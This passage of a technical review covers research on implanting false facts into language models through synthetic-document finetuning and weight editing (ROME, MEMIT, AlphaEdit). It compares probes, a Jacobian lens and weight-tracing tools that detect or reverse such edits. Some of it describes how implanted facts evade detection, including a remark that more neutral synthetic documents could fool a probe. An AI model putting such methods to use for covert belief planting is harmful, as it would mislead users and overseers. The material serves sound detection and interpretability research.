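Slocum and colleagues trained their standard probe on the residual stream at layer 35 of the 70-billion-parameter model. They used 200 true and false statements built from DBpedia14, a dataset that sorts entities into 14 categories. In each statement, a user describes an entity, such as an airline, and offers two categories, and the assistant picks either the correct one or the incorrect one. The probe also worked well on other sets of simple true and false statements.

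They then applied the probe to 40 two-option questions about each implanted fact. For gravity, the options were the correct inverse-square law and the implanted inverse-cube law. The implanted fact earned a point if the probe labeled the new answer true and the original answer false. An edit that made both answers look true would therefore score no better than one that changed nothing.

On this probe, prompting and SDF both scored highly on most facts, but not on the most obviously false ones. Slocum and colleagues plot AlphaEdit's results without stating a number, and they report high rates only for prompting and SDF.

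Prompted facts scored high on the probe, even though a prompt changes no weights and the model often dropped these facts under pressure. The probe may therefore measure what counts as true in the current context, even if it is false. When Slocum and colleagues added an instruction to scrutinize possible false training, the probe's score fell more for prompted facts than for SDF facts.

The scores for prompting and SDF were more moderate when the researchers replaced the two-option questions with ordinary chat answers. The probe also labeled many false answers true in the original model, so it probably generalized less well to that format.

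### A stricter probe

In a separate experiment, Slocum and colleagues tested whether any single direction could distinguish implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and also included 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained probes at layer 15 on 59 of these 60 subject areas and tested each probe on the one left out.

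The implanted true facts serve as a control. They keep the probe from simply learning to recognize facts that came from synthetic documents, because it has to label some of those facts true and others false.

The table shows which SDF facts the probe failed to identify as false.

| Class | Example of an implanted claim | SDF facts that evaded the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | All |
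| Events before the training data end | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | None |
| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | None |

The probe distinguished most implanted falsehoods from true statements. The exceptions were the most plausible facts implanted with SDF, and Slocum and colleagues report none for prompting or AlphaEdit. They again give no separate figure for AlphaEdit.

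The events after the cutoff are weak evidence of successful editing, because the model had no earlier answer to replace and many of the claims were already plausible to it. One of them, an attack on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, happened, though its inclusion in the published list may be a mistake. The three earlier events are more informative, since they contradict the training data. A CounterFact edit such as placing Slovenia in Antarctica is closer to the egregious class, where the probe detected every SDF fact.

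Slocum and colleagues describe the edited facts that the probes missed as linearly indiscriminable from genuine knowledge. The test supports a narrower conclusion, that no direction learned from the other 59 areas worked on these facts. Activations in this model have 4,096 dimensions, so a probe trained on a few dozen statements about one fact could almost certainly separate those statements, but the direction it learned would be specific to that fact.

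### Distinguishable does not mean disbelieved

Slocum and colleagues warn that the model does not necessarily disbelieve a fact that the probe detects. The activations could differ because of how the fact entered the model, for example because synthetic documents use different words from ordinary text.

They found evidence of such traces. When they removed the implanted true facts from the probe's training data, the probe detected more of the false events from before the cutoff. It still missed the false events from after the cutoff and some of those from before it.

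They also examined what the stricter probe responds to, using a version whose direction is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. They compared this direction with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, most of which people can interpret. Some of the 20 best-matching features pointed toward falsehood and responded to conspiracy theories, false claims about geography and hypothetical questions such as how long a snail would take to go around the moon. Others pointed toward truth and responded to things that are normal, conventional or cautious.

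The features for normality suggest that the probe may have learned to detect the tone of the synthetic documents, which has little to do with belief. These documents often describe the implanted fact as surprising or unexpected, and they use such words far more often than web text does. If the probe does detect this tone, writing the documents more neutrally could reduce the number of implanted facts it detects without improving how well the model uses them.

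### Whether AlphaEdit had a fair test

AlphaEdit takes a subject, a relation and a new object, but Slocum and colleagues wanted to insert a story, so they turned each clause into a sentence and had Claude rewrite it in the required form. They report that short subjects and objects worked best, but that too little context left the edits disconnected. For example, "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" does not identify the amendment. Adding the state and year before the subject makes the sentence clear but also changes the key.

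A story has another problem that more careful wording can't fully solve. Many of its clauses concern the same subject, such as the Kansas amendment's passage, its margin and the abortion ban it triggered. If their keys match, these edits all receive the same change, just like the facts about John Smith. Slocum and colleagues tried adding many rewrites of each claim, but this didn't consistently improve results.

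The experiment may also not have tested standard AlphaEdit. The paper describes an update to the up-projection matrix of one MLP layer, the first of the layer's two matrices, but AlphaEdit normally changes the second matrix in several layers. This may only be an error in the description.

Another difficulty is that the probe's questions put chat text before the subject, include both possible answers and end in a letter such as "B". An edit that makes "Antarctica" likely after a short sentence may not affect the activations at that letter.

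The comparison is a fair test of which method can implant a story, and the researchers tried several versions of AlphaEdit. It is much weaker evidence of whether a successful edit to one triple resembles genuine knowledge, because if AlphaEdit failed to insert the story at all, a probe would correctly detect the original knowledge. A better test, which Slocum and colleagues do not report, would make single edits, keep those that succeed on the plain prompt, and compare the probe's readings for the new and original statements with its readings for genuine facts.

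### Words for falsity in the middle layers

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, looked for signs of disbelief without training a truth probe. They used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that first multiplies the residual stream by a matrix Jˡ:

scores = U × norm(Jˡhˡ)

Here hˡ is the residual stream at layer l, U is the output matrix and norm is the model's final rescaling step. The matrix Jˡ approximates how a small change at layer l affects the final residual stream. The scores therefore indicate which words the activations at that layer push the model toward, including words it never outputs.

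The main experiments used Qwen3-8B. Sutradhar and Roger fitted the lens on 24 general texts and listed 50 words for falsity, 15 in English and 35 in Chinese, including "wrong", "mistaken" and "bogus". They put a fact in the system prompt and read the lens right after it, before any question. At each layer they counted how many of the lens's top ten tokens were on the list. The table gives the average count for layers 16 to 28.

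| Model | Fact in the prompt | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF | False facts used to train other SDF models | 0.324 |

Words for falsity appeared when the original model processed a false fact, but almost never when an SDF model processed the one it had been trained on. They still appeared when the SDF model processed other false facts, which shows that SDF did not remove the signal altogether.

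SDF may still have weakened it, since 0.324 is well below 0.534. Another result from the same paper suggests how. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as the "Ondari River", were real or fictional. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 1%, while the SDF models gave it 34%. Training on confident documents about one false fact apparently made the models more likely to accept other falsehoods. Questions about neighboring subjects would not reveal this loss of specificity.

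It is also hard to tell from the lens whether a model has accepted a fact or the signal has weakened generally. Sutradhar and Roger trained another model on documents about roughly a thousand facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a marked part of the prompt. When a new false fact was placed there, the reading was only 0.013. But the reading for a separate set of false statements outside the markers also fell, from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 after training. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave similar results, so a mismatch between the lens and the changed weights is an unlikely cause.

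They compared these readings with behavior by telling the models twice that a fact was wrong. The original model kept to the false fact in 0.6% of conversations, and the model trained on many facts did so in 47%. But within the trained model, the reading did not predict which facts it would keep to (rank correlation 0.03). After further training that rewarded it for presenting the facts as its own knowledge, the correlation was −0.37, meaning that it tended to keep to facts with higher falsity readings less often.

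Sutradhar and Roger did not apply the lens to models edited with ROME or AlphaEdit. Doing so could show whether a successful weight edit also removes the falsity signal.

### Reading an implanted fact from unrelated text

Implanted facts can also leave traces in a model's activations on unrelated text. Slocum and colleagues ran 2,000 samples of web text through Qwen3-1.7B before and after SDF and averaged the difference in activations at layer 15. They then used Patchscopes, which involves inserting an activation vector into another prompt and examining the words the model predicts from it. Many of the top 20 words concerned the implanted fact.

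This trace came from plain SDF, without the measures used in the main experiments. Mixing in ordinary text or training on fewer synthetic documents weakened it, but using fewer documents also made the implanted fact less secure. In other tests, the models sometimes mentioned the fact in answers to loosely related questions.

A single locate-then-edit change should leave a weaker trace of this kind, because unrelated text usually has little whitened similarity to the edited key. Newer tools, such as activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, translate activations into free text instead of lists of words. Sutradhar and Roger discuss both but use the Jacobian lens in their experiments on false facts.

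### Tracing an edit from the weights

Earlier detectors used activations or output probabilities to judge whether a particular fact had been edited, so someone first had to supply a list of suspect facts. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the new answer from the edited weights alone, without the prompt, the subject or the original matrix.

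Their method, EditScope, trains a model to predict an edit's new answer from the edited matrix. They put a matrix from a known edit into the model, feed in the same five meaningless tokens each time, and train the other weights in one layer until the model outputs the new answer. They repeat this with 600 edited matrices and then test the model on matrices it has not seen. For the Slovenia edit, success would mean producing "Antarctica" without any mention of Slovenia in the input.

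| Method | Model | Relations seen in training | New relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| ROME | GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% |
| ROME | Llama-3-8B | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 87.5% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 83.4% |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama-3-8B | 2.8% | 0.1% |

Youssef and colleagues attribute the success on ROME to the excessive strength of its edits. Their singular value decomposition of the edited matrix supports this explanation. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest component changed the layer's output in almost the same direction as the edit, with a cosine of 0.98, so one inserted fact had become the most prominent feature of a matrix that helps store many others. The cosine was 0.77 in GPT-J but only 0.20 in Llama-3-8B, where several of the strongest components each partly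 resembled the edit.

Removing the strongest components can undo an edit. When the best number of components was removed, the next token matched the unedited model's in 94% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 80% for GPT-J and Llama-3-8B, and 63% for Qwen2.5-7B. This fits the earlier evidence that the old answer remains available after an edit. But the measure is loose, because the unedited model often didn't continue with the fact. After "Last Comic Standing was released on", for example, it produced "DVD" rather than a television network.

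The same procedure can help tell whether a matrix has been edited. Youssef and colleagues removed between 0 and 15 components and counted the different continuations the model gave for ordinary Wikipedia text. In GPT-J, the average was 2.46 for matrices edited with ROME and 1.37 for unedited ones. In Llama-3-8B, the averages were closer, at 1.84 and 1.36. These averages do not show how often a detector would misjudge a single matrix.

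A simple classifier could also recover the edited relation from the weights. With 30 possible relations, it was right 65% of the time for GPT-2 XL and 27% for Llama-3-8B, compared with about 4% for a random baseline.

It is harder to explain why tracing barely works on AlphaEdit. Youssef and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit overfits less to the new answer. But Gupta and colleagues found that new answers in Llama-3-8B were almost as probable with AlphaEdit as with MEMIT. Alternatively, AlphaEdit's projection may keep EditScope's meaningless tokens from triggering the edit. Differences between models could also contribute, because no model in the experiment was tested with both MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

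AlphaEdit edits were also harder to remove. The best result for Llama-3-8B required removing 2,162 of a possible 4,096 components from each edited matrix, and only 64% of next tokens then matched the original.

An edit that is hard to trace can still be poorly integrated. Models edited with AlphaEdit, for example, often reverted to the original answer in the tests of superficial editing. SDF left traces even in unrelated text, but models kept its facts most reliably when challenged.
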